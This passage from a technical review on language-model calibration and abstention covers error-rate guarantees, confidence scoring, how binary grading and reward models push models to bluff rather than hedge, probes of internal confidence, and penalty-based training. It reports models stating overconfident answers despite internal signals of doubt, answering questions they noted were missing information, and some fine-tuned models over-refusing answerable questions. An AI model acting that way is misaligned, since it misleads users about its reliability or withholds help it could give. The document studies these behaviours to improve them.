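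The study didn't match the coverage of the filter and the models trained to abstain, but coverage was nearly equal in one pair. One version trained to abstain answered 31.0% of questions and got 25.7% of those wrong, while the trained filter answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each figure pools two thresholds, the abstention training was brief and used only 504 questions, and results varied widely between runs. Terven and colleagues don't conclude that such training can't work.

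The two studies had different results on whether abstention training beats filtering the answers of a model without that training, probably because Zhang and colleagues trained their model on up to 10,000 questions, which also improved its answers. In both studies, abstention training was not clearly better than a good filter at choosing which answers to withhold.

### Bounding the error rate

A threshold that worked on past answers may have worked by luck. Statistical methods can allow for this by using questions with known answers that played no part in building the score. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do so with confidence intervals. For each candidate threshold, they count the accepted answers, n, and the errors among them, k, and calculate a cautious upper limit on the true error rate. The simpler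 of their two limits is

Upper limit = k ÷ n + √[ln(1 ÷ γ) ÷ 2n]

where γ is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. They then choose the most permissive threshold whose limit is within the target.

Suppose a threshold accepts 500 answers, 30 of them wrong, and the target is 10%. With γ at 5%, the formula gives 6% + 5.5%, or 11.5%, so the threshold fails. The other limit, Clopper-Pearson, uses the exact probabilities for counts of errors and is about 8%, so the threshold passes. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the proof divides γ by the number of thresholds. Dong and Shinnou skipped this correction in their experiments, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their results.

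Certifying a low error rate takes a lot of data. Even if every accepted answer is right, it takes 59 of them to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence using the Clopper–Pearson limit, and 299 to certify at most 1%.

On TriviaQA, with a target error rate of 5%, the method let Llama-3.1-8B answer 72% of questions with a 4.2% error rate. Other models did much worse on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Vicuna-7B got 41% of them wrong, and the method found no acceptable threshold for a 5% target in any of 100 trials. Vicuna-13B answered only 13% of questions even with a 10% target. When no threshold meets a target, the method flags the target as unattainable, which is more useful than a filter that misses its target without warning.

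The guarantee also covers only what the grader counts as an error. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, and by that standard Qwen2.5-7B got 12.5% wrong. Judging from Zhang and colleagues' figures, the same model got about 40% wrong when another language model graded its answers. Different prompts and questions may explain part of the gap, but a lenient grader would make any guarantee easier to meet and less meaningful.

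### When the questions change

These guarantees assume that the calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source and only chance determines which group a question falls into. The model and its settings must also stay the same. The guarantees apply to accepted answers as a group, so the error rate for one kind of question can be well above the target even if the overall rate meets it.

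Salem and colleagues set a single threshold for a 10% error rate, then changed the mix of easy and hard questions. The error rate exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials. Setting separate thresholds by difficulty gives some protection but leaves more questions unanswered. With the original mix of ARC-Challenge questions, separate thresholds reduced the share that Qwen3-4B answered from 85% to 48%, and its error rate from 7.0% to 1.8%.

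Terven and colleagues applied their filter to a new set of questions without adjusting it. They had used TriviaQA to convert its scores into probabilities of being correct, so accepting only answers above 85% should have kept the error rate below 15%.

| Accept only above | Error rate if the probabilities hold | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Below 35% | 16.2% | 45.7% |
| 85% | Below 15% | 11.3% | 33.8% |

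NQ-Open, like TriviaQA, consists of short factual questions, so this was a fairly mild change. The filter still ranked the NQ-Open answers quite well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its probabilities were far too high. Strict grading explains some of the errors. A reviewer checked a sample of 150 responses from both sets and found that 40 the automatic grader had marked wrong were right. With those corrected, the filter's overall score on NQ-Open was about the same as the score for refusing every question.

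### Scoring confidence by its consequences

Expected calibration error treats a gap of 20 points the same way whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a measure that penalises overconfidence more heavily. Their Behavioral Alignment Score imagines users who accept an answer if its stated confidence is at least t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). For a user with a threshold of 90%, one error therefore cancels nine right answers. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the score for an answer with stated confidence s:

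Right answer: s

Wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | −5.91 |

Too little confidence in a right answer loses at most 1 point, while too much confidence in a wrong one can lose any number of points. The expected score is still highest when the stated confidence, s, honestly matches the probability, p, that the answer is right, because the expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s), which peaks at s = p.

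Refusing every question scores 0, so a negative score means that users who acted on the model's confidence would on average have been better off ignoring the model. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. All twelve scored above 0 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and below 0 on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium were nearly identical on SimpleQA by the usual measures, with calibration errors of 68% and 69% and almost the same area under the risk–coverage curve. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because more of Llama's errors came with confidence close to 100%.

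Correcting Llama's confidence reports with held-out data raised its score to 0.02. Using the reports was then no longer harmful, but it was about as useful as refusing every question. Asking the model for three possible answers with a probability for each raised the score to −0.25 without held-out data.

The heavy penalty also makes the score sensitive to single errors. One error at 99.9% confidence cancels the credit for about six right answers, and an error at exactly 100% would make the score minus infinity unless the evaluator caps the confidence. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports large negative scores for agents' stated confidence and notes that a single failed task with near-certain confidence can dominate the result.

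### What filtering does to each report

A threshold turns any score into one of two reports, "keep" or "discard", whose likelihood ratios can be compared. The table compares them for Qwen-7B's self-check, using figures calculated from Phalod's published error rates.

| Questions | Share kept | Wrong among kept | Wrong among discarded | "Keep" counts | "Discard" counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 80% | 27% | 91% | 1.8 to 1 for | 15 to 1 against |
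| ARC-Challenge | 50% | 12% | 68% | 4.8 to 1 for | 3.1 to 1 against |
| TruthfulQA | 80% | 40% | 78% | 1.4 to 1 for | 3.9 to 1 against |
| TruthfulQA | 50% | 35% | 59% | 1.6 to 1 for | 1.6 to 1 against |

On ARC-Challenge, the more informative report switches from "discard" to "keep" as the cutoff gets stricter, which signal detection theory predicts. Anyone who can see the underlying score can therefore set the cutoff to make either report the more informative one, but someone who sees only "sure" or "unsure" has to accept the model's cutoff.

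A filter can be right about nearly everything it discards and still leave too many errors for uses where mistakes do serious harm. When the filter discarded 20% of the answers on ARC-Challenge, 91% of the discarded answers were wrong, but so were 27% of those that remained. Using the remaining answers does more good than harm only if one error does less harm than 2.7 right answers do good. If one error cancels the benefit of nine right answers, then for the benefit to match the harm, the user has to discard more than half of the answers on ARC-Challenge and more than 99% on TruthfulQA.

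## Why do models say they are sure so often?

Models probably sound sure so often because the tests developers aim to do well on and the ratings they train models on both favour a plain answer over an admission of doubt. Ignorance is only part of the cause, since a model's internal activity contains information about its likely errors that is missing from its answers. Pressure against hedging could make the few remaining hedges more informative, but only if it removes the weakest doubts first.

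### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared language models to students who guess on a hard exam. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, then

Expected score for guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Expected score for "I don't know" = 0

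When a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", guessing raises a model's expected score if it has any chance of being right. A model with no information about someone's birthday still has a one in 365 chance of guessing it, so this grading gives it no reason to say it doesn't know.

The *Nature* version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), also reviews ten influential benchmarks. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so a bluff can still score higher than an honest refusal. Developers use scores like these to choose their data, training methods and models, so a benchmark can influence a model that was never trained on it.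 Kalai and colleagues infer this last step from developers' incentives; they did not develop one model under each kind of grading and compare them.

One experiment shows how scoring by accuracy can favour the less reliable of two models. Researchers gave two small OpenAI models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

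| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |

In the first test, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

The second test also works as a forced-answer test for GPT-5-mini. The model answered an extra 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. If the instruction left its other answers unchanged, an abstention lowered the odds that the model's answer would have been right by a factor of 2.8, and a decision to answer raised them by the same factor. The two were equally informative because this model had no overall leaning towards answering.

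Binary grading explains why models rarely say "I don't know" better than it explains why they rarely say "perhaps". A grader that checks only whether the date is right gives "probably 1932" and "certainly 1932" the same score, so some other pressure must explain why models seldom hedge the answers they do give.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors themselves to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling from examples, but no pattern would let it work out a birthday it has never seen. In a simplified setting, they prove that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce these errors, for instance by teaching the model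 to abstain. Without such training, the model is likely to state an invented birthday as flatly as a real one, since it produces both in the same way.

### Stating the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues propose putting the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. If an error costs L points and abstaining costs nothing, a model should answer only when

p − (1 − p) × L > 0, which means p > L ÷ (1 + L)

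A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer sets a confidence target of 50%, a 3-point penalty sets it at 75%, and a 9-point penalty sets it at 90%. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, but evaluators have usually done it without telling the model. A model that sees the rule can guess when there is no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

One experiment tested whether open rubrics would change what developers adopt, using a simple way of reducing errors on four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's ordinary accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, because some of the answers it withheld were right. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the same method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models' scores improved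 too.

All four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, each model scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that models responded even less to penalties for wrong answers. The study gave 11 frontier models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models were allowed to abstain and were told that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and neither rate changed much with the penalty. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers everything and gets 90% right would average −9.1 points per question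 (0.9 − 100 × 0.1).

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that a prompt can't override a trained habit of answering. That seems too strong, given that the four models in the *Nature* study did adjust. The difference may come from the questions, since a model may detect that it lacks an obscure fact more easily than it detects a mistake in its own calculation. The models also differed, and some newer ones abstain readily. In the Arctic science test by Wilcox and colleagues, ChatGPT Astra declined to answer 63% of the questions that had a valid answer.

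A model could also ignore a penalty because it overrates its chances. If it gives every answer a 99.9% chance of being right, then by its own estimate it should answer even when an error loses 100 points. To distinguish this from a tendency to answer despite low confidence, researchers would have to collect the model's confidence in each answer and check whether it answers only when that confidence justifies the risk.

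Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are limited because users rarely state a threshold. A good score shows that a model can adjust its caution when told the stakes, but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves when a student asks about a bridge without mentioning them.

### Raters and reward models that mark down doubt

Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), discourages hedging more directly. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

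In 2024, Zhou and colleagues examined public collections of human ratings and found weakeners, phrases that express doubt such as "I think", in 5.0% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.5% of those they preferred. Strengtheners, which express certainty, were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked doubt without favouring emphatic certainty. A reward model trained on these ratings gave plain openings an average score of 4.03, openings with strengtheners 0.82 and openings with weakeners −1.86. In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, models without preference training used more weakeners than strengtheners, while models with it used more strengtheners.

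Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores to answers. Reward models consistently gave a higher reward to an answer with a score of 7 to 10 than to the same answer with a score of 0 to 3, whether raters had preferred or rejected that answer. Language models also reported mostly high confidence after preference training, while their earlier versions used more of the scale.

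*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how models put uncertainty into words, cites a 2023 finding that models' stated percentages became better calibrated after preference training, while the probabilities they assigned to their words became worse calibrated. The review also attributes part of the bias toward sounding sure to the text used in pretraining, so preference training may amplify a bias that already exists.

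The bias against hedging has survived in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the one that led a standard leaderboard. They argue that a reward model able to answer a question should rank the possible replies in this order:

1. a right answer stated plainly
2. a right answer with a hedge
3. a wrong answer with a hedge
4. a wrong answer stated plainly

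They created the hedged versions by opening the reply with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging the right answer made the reward models, on average, 22.6 percentage points less likely to choose it over a wrong one. The accuracy of the leaderboard's top model fell from about 73% to about 46%, which is below chance. The smallest drop, 9 points, was in the older model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, but that model chose no better than chance to begin with.

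The reward models also gave higher scores to wrong answers without hedging. On school mathematics, the top model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher less than 1% of the time.

Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated hedged from plain answers, and removed it. On average, the penalty for hedging a right answer almost disappeared. Each reward model now tended to prefer plain answers on questions it had judged correctly and hedged answers on questions it had judged incorrectly. Because they changed the activity and observed the effect, this is causal evidence that a general penalty for hedging had been masking useful information. They did not train language models with the reward models, so we don't know how much the change would affect what users read.

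Penalising long answers could make models sound sure even more often. Reward models have often favoured long answers, so some developers add a penalty for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this penalty removes hedges because they take up extra words. In its one experiment, a length penalty lowered both accuracy and AUROC on trivia, but the experiment didn't test whether lost hedges were the cause.

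### Training on answers that a computer can check

Developers train reasoning models partly on problems whose answers a program can check. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so developers use binary grading to train these models as well as to choose between them.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions they should decline because they lack information, contain a false assumption or have no agreed answer. Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining, even as it made their answers more accurate. The paper also tested one family of models, Tülu, after successive stages of training, and the stage with computer-checked rewards reduced appropriate abstention. Comparing stages within one family gives clearer evidence of a cause than comparing unrelated models would.

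Larger models were no better at abstaining in *AbstentionBench*, but *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain more reliably. The effect of size probably depends on the models and questions. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, improved abstention in *AbstentionBench*, so at least part of the loss can be reversed without retraining.

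Reasoning models sometimes detect that a question is missing information and answer it anyway. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, with no rate given for the first sixteen. A model may write in its reasoning that a rate is missing and still give a total.

In the study's main experiment, a model trained on a single unanswerable question to imitate a copy of itself that had received a two-sentence instruction to abstain. On new unanswerable problems, the trained model overrode its own doubts just over a tenth as often as before. Classifiers reading its internal activity detected missing information about as well before training as after. The training caused the change in behaviour, but the classifier results are only correlational. Together they suggest the model could already detect missing information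 before training but failed to act on it.

### Internal signals and stated confidence

An unanswerable question is visibly missing something. When a question has an answer and the model gets it wrong, the model may have no internal signal that its answer is doubtful, or it may have one that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Researchers look for such signals with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows only that this activity is correlated with what the probe predicts. To find out whether a signal affects what the model writes, researchers have to alter the signal and see whether the output changes.

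Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times to measure its accuracy on that question, then trained a probe to predict this accuracy from the model's activity just before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with measured accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

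A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. Each probe picks out a direction in the space of possible activity. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The directions for accuracy and stated confidence had a similarity below 0.04. The model seems to represent its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state.

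This result is correlational, and it is less striking than it sounds because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found that they overlapped about as little as random sets. Even if the directions are perpendicular, the two quantities can rise and fall together across real questions. Gemma's stated confidence predicted which of its trivia answers were right with an AUROC of 0.74, so it does carry some information about accuracy.

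The relationship also changed with the prompt. When models only rated their chances of solving a problem, the activity associated with high confidence partly resembled the activity associated with high accuracy, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When they also solved the problem in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar suggest, but did not test, that signs of effort raise confidence and are strongest on the problems a model finds hardest.

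Their causal evidence concerns stated confidence. On mathematics problems, adding the confidence direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activity raised its average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. They then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and adjusted the model's activity until its stated confidence was close to the target. Mistral-7B's expected calibration error fell from 35 points to 3. Because the probe set the targets, the experiment shows that the model contained useful information, but not that it would use that information without help.

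Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's activity at the line break after its answer, before the self-check instruction. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted whether Gemma would accept or reject the answer with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of visible signals. The 0.958 figure measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, which is often mistaken, not how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

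A weaker result is better evidence of hidden knowledge because it concerns whether an answer was right. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and a probe of the same activity predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the visible signals did no better than chance. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.774 and the visible signals 0.568. These results are also correlations, but they suggest that a model's activity can be a better predictor than its stated confidence of which errors it can fix.

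Kumaran and colleagues also intervened by blurring the words of the answer in Gemma's input, which reduced its sensitivity to errors (d′) from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought d′ back to 0.89, so that activity is enough to drive most of Gemma's error detection. But it isn't essential, since removing it from an intact run made no difference, apparently because the last word of the answer carries the same information. A probe could read the verdict just as well at two later positions, but restoring the activity there had no effect, so a probe can evidently find information that the model doesn't use.

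If the information is present, something else must be raising stated confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause in two models with 3 billion parameters. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and traced how the change spread through the model. About 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of the effect. Cutting them reduced the model's internal preference for high confidence numbers over low ones by 74% to 79%.

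Adjusting the ten most important components lowered Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.49 to 0.11, and a 7-billion-parameter version improved similarly. This is causal evidence that a small part of each model inflates its stated confidence. But a lower calibration error doesn't mean the model has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues found these connections using cases in which inserting the right answer made the model less confident, meaning it rated its own wrong answer higher. Because they selected cases with this pattern, their study doesn't show how common it is, but other studies suggest a similar pattern. Jin and colleagues found that models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors, and Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will commit to an answer better than it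 predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran's result is correlational, and Jin and colleagues compared models' verdicts without altering the models' internals.

These results may mean that stated confidence partly measures how strongly a model favours an answer over the alternatives. That would often be a good guide to whether the answer is right, but not when the model consistently makes the same error.

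### Do the surviving hedges mean more?

A hedge that appears despite this pressure may be especially informative, but that depends on which hedges the pressure has removed.

By the same bell-curve calculation as before, a model with Gemma's sensitivity and accuracy on trivia but no leaning towards "yes" would express doubt about 348 of 1,000 answers. Suppose training then removes about three quarters of those doubts.

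| Doubts that training removes | Right answers doubted | Wrong answers doubted | A doubt counts | Right when no doubt appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 196 | 4 to 1 against | 92% |
| The weakest | 11 | 75 | 21 to 1 against | 81% |
| A random selection | 38 | 49 | 4 to 1 against | 79% |
| The strongest | 61 | 26 | 1.3 to 1 against | 76% |
| All of them | 0 | 0 | Nothing to weigh | 75.5% |

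The remaining doubts become more informative only if training removes the weakest ones first. If it removes doubts at random, the rest are exactly as informative as before. If it removes the strongest, the rest are close to worthless. In every case, the answers given without a doubt become less reliable. Even in the best case, the model now flags only 75 of its 245 errors, down from 196.

There is some reason to expect training against hedging to suppress weak doubts before strong ones. Suppose a model hedges 99% of the time when its doubt is strong and 50% when it is weak. If training divides the odds of hedging by 20 in both cases, the model will hedge on 83% of its strong doubts and 5% of its weak ones. Dividing the odds by 20 again lowers those rates to 20% and almost zero, so the same pressure eventually suppresses strong doubts too. Training in the opposite direction can make models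 too cautious. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), two models fine-tuned to abstain declined more than half of the questions that had an answer.

Training would have to penalise strong doubts less than weak ones to preserve them, and most current reward models show little sign of doing so. On school mathematics, the four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred a plain right answer to a hedged one at least 99% of the time, whether or not they had judged the question correctly. The clear exception was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers. It preferred the plain version 85% of the time on questions it had judged correctly, but only 24% of the time on those it had misjudged. Training with that preference could protect justified hedges. These percentages show how often a reward model preferred the plain answer,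 but not by how much, so they can't establish whether training would penalise strong doubts less.

There is little evidence from trained language models. Gemma's rare but informative "no" looks like the second row of the table, but without the same test on Gemma before preference training, we can't tell whether training made it more informative. Leng and colleagues compared models before and after ordinary preference training and found that the AUROC of stated confidence fell. This counts against the idea that the remaining variation in confidence becomes more meaningful, but it isn't decisive, because AUROC covers the whole scale and the lowest reports could have improved while the rest got worse.

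When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express their confidence, the hedges were not very informative either. Across nine models from 2023, 32% of answers with a hedge were right, compared with 53% of answers with an expression of certainty. The request probably made the models express weak doubts they would otherwise leave out, so these figures are limited evidence about hedges that models volunteer. A better test would give one model the same questions before and after preference training, without asking for hedges, and count how many hedges appear with right and wrong answers.

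The case in the last row of the table is the easiest to find in practice. On SimpleQA, o4-mini declined about one question in 38 and got 77% of all the questions wrong. A user could have learned about only a tiny fraction of its errors from those abstentions, however informative they were.

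## What does training that rewards hedging do to the two reports?

Training a model to say "I don't know" tends to make those words weaker evidence of an error, and to make its choice to answer stronger evidence that the answer is right. In the clearest experiment, "I don't know" from the most cautious model counted only about 2.5 to 1 against an answer, compared with about 15 to 1 from a mildly cautious one. If the penalty for errors is too high, a model can stop answering altogether, which makes both reports uninformative. Developers can avoid this by rewarding accurate confidence numbers instead of abstentions.

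### Pricing an error

Unlike a binary reward, a ternary reward scores "I don't know" above a wrong answer, usually with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right earns p − λ × (1 − p) on average, so answering beats abstaining only if p is above λ ÷ (1 + λ). The open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues set the same threshold, but they state the penalty in the question, where frontier models often ignore it. A ternary reward applies the penalty during training, so a model can learn the threshold by trial and error. If λ is 0, a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining, so guessing never lowers the score and the reward is binary again.

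### Five models with five penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version of this training Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate model for each penalty and kept almost everything else the same. They started with Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got only a few percent wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones.

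Its "I don't know" did not always mean that an answer looked doubtful. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that the researchers read, the stated reason was time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". Only 14% came after a line of reasoning had reached a dead end. The prompt told the models to abstain if they couldn't finish within a length limit, so some of these abstentions were just a result of following that instruction.

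The second experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. Each model attempted 2,538 problems 16 times.

| Penalty λ | Answer only above | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
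| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced wrong answers by 5.2 percentage points and right answers by less than one point. Raising it from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by another 2.5 points but right answers by 19 points, so nearly eight right answers were lost for each error avoided. That is still worthwhile for someone who loses ten times as much from an error as they gain from a right answer.

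The error rates are slightly too high, because between 10% and 21% of the "wrong" answers differed from the reference only in notation. Mohamadi and colleagues also used the same 2,538 problems to choose which version of each model to report, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

A user can't yet get all five behaviours from one model. When the researchers trained a single model on all five penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the five separate models.

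### "I don't know" gets weaker as it gets more common

To find out whether the abstentions were justified, Mohamadi and colleagues looked at how the λ = 0 model did on the problems each of the other models skipped. The λ = 0 model almost always answers, so they could use its answers as a substitute for forcing the other models to answer. They counted a problem as skipped if at least half of the 16 attempts ended in "I don't know".

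The λ = 0 model got 88.5% of the 2,538 problems right, or about 2,246, and missed about 292. The λ = 1 model skipped 154 problems, and the λ = 0 model got only 33.6% of those right, or about 52. The λ = 1 model therefore skipped 35% of the problems the λ = 0 model missed and 2.3% of those it got right, a ratio of about 15 to 1. It answered 97.7% of the problems the λ = 0 model got right and 65% of those it missed, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1.

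| Penalty λ | Problems skipped | λ = 0 model right on these | λ = 0 model right on the rest | "I don't know" counts | Choosing to answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 33.6% | 92.0% | 15 to 1 against | 1.5 to 1 for |
| 2 | 200 | 41.4% | 92.5% | 11 to 1 against | 1.6 to 1 for |
| 5 | 321 | 54.8% | 93.4% | 6 to 1 against | 1.8 to 1 for |
| 10 | 878 | 75.2% | 95.5% | 2.5 to 1 against | 2.8 to 1 for |

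The last three columns are calculated from the published rates, using the λ = 0 model as the standard for comparison. By that standard, the asymmetry between the two reports is large at λ = 1 and gone at λ = 10.

Signal detection theory predicts this if training mainly moves the cutoff. Raising the penalty λ from 1 to 10 moves the criterion c from about −1.2, close to Gemma's on trivia, to about 0. Sensitivity falls slightly, from a d′ of about 1.6 to 1.2, so the higher penalty doesn't make the model better at spotting its own errors.

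Using the λ = 0 model as the yardstick could mislead, because each penalised model might have done better or worse than it on the skipped problems. But accuracy was close where the models can be compared. The λ = 10 model was right in 95.8% of its answers, and the λ = 0 model was right 95.5% of the time on the problems that the λ = 10 model usually answered. So the penalised models became more reliable almost entirely by skipping problems.

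The λ = 10 model could probably have solved most of the problems it skipped. Skipping them was still the right policy on average, because a 75% chance of being right is well below the 91% its reward requires. The other three models also skipped problems on which the λ = 0 model's accuracy was below their threshold. An "I don't know" from the λ = 10 model means something like "less than 91% sure", and a reader who takes it to mean "probably wrong" will usually be mistaken.

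The bar rises further above the model's ability on medical questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and tested it on 4,183 new ones. The λ = 0 model got half of them right.

| Penalty λ | Questions skipped | λ = 0 model right on these | "I don't know" counts | Choosing to answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
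| 1 | 2,020 | 37.6% | 1.7 to 1 against | 1.6 to 1 for |
| 2 | 3,448 | 43.6% | 1.3 to 1 against | 4 to 1 for |
| 5 | 3,958 | 47.6% | 1.1 to 1 against | 15 to 1 for |

The ratios again come from a calculation that uses the λ = 0 model as the yardstick, and the 15 is rough because it depends on about 14 wrong answers. The two reports start out about equally informative and end up with the asymmetry reversed. On MATH, a threshold of 50% is far below the model's usual accuracy, so only questions it is unusually likely to get wrong fall under it. On the medical questions, 50% is the model's usual accuracy, and when the threshold is 83% almost every question falls under it, which makes an answer the rare and informative report.

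The same models showed the same trend on MedQA, a set of longer clinical questions they hadn't trained on. At λ = 1, "I don't know" was 2 to 1 against and choosing to answer was 1.2 to 1 in favour. At λ = 2, they were 1.3 to 1 against and 3 to 1 in favour. The prompt alone can't explain any of this, because before the penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered the medical model's abstention rate from 6.6% to 5.9%.

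A cautious model's abstentions are useful mainly as a reason to ask another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each MATH problem to the λ = 10 model first, then to the λ = 5, 2 and 1 models in turn until one answered. This chain got 88.5% of the problems right, the same as the λ = 0 model alone, but got 6.9% wrong, compared with that model's 11.4%. It needed about 1.5 attempts per problem.

### Binary and ternary rewards compared

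The λ = 0 runs show what happens when errors carry no penalty. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the two kinds of reward more directly by training the same models with both. The binary reward gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The ternary reward raises the score for abstaining to 0, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%.

Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question and grades each reply against the others:

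Advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has two replies, one wrong and one "I don't know". Under the binary reward, both score −1, so both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the ternary reward, the wrong answer scores −1 and the abstention scores 0, which gives them advantages of −1 and +1.

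The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Binary | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Ternary | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

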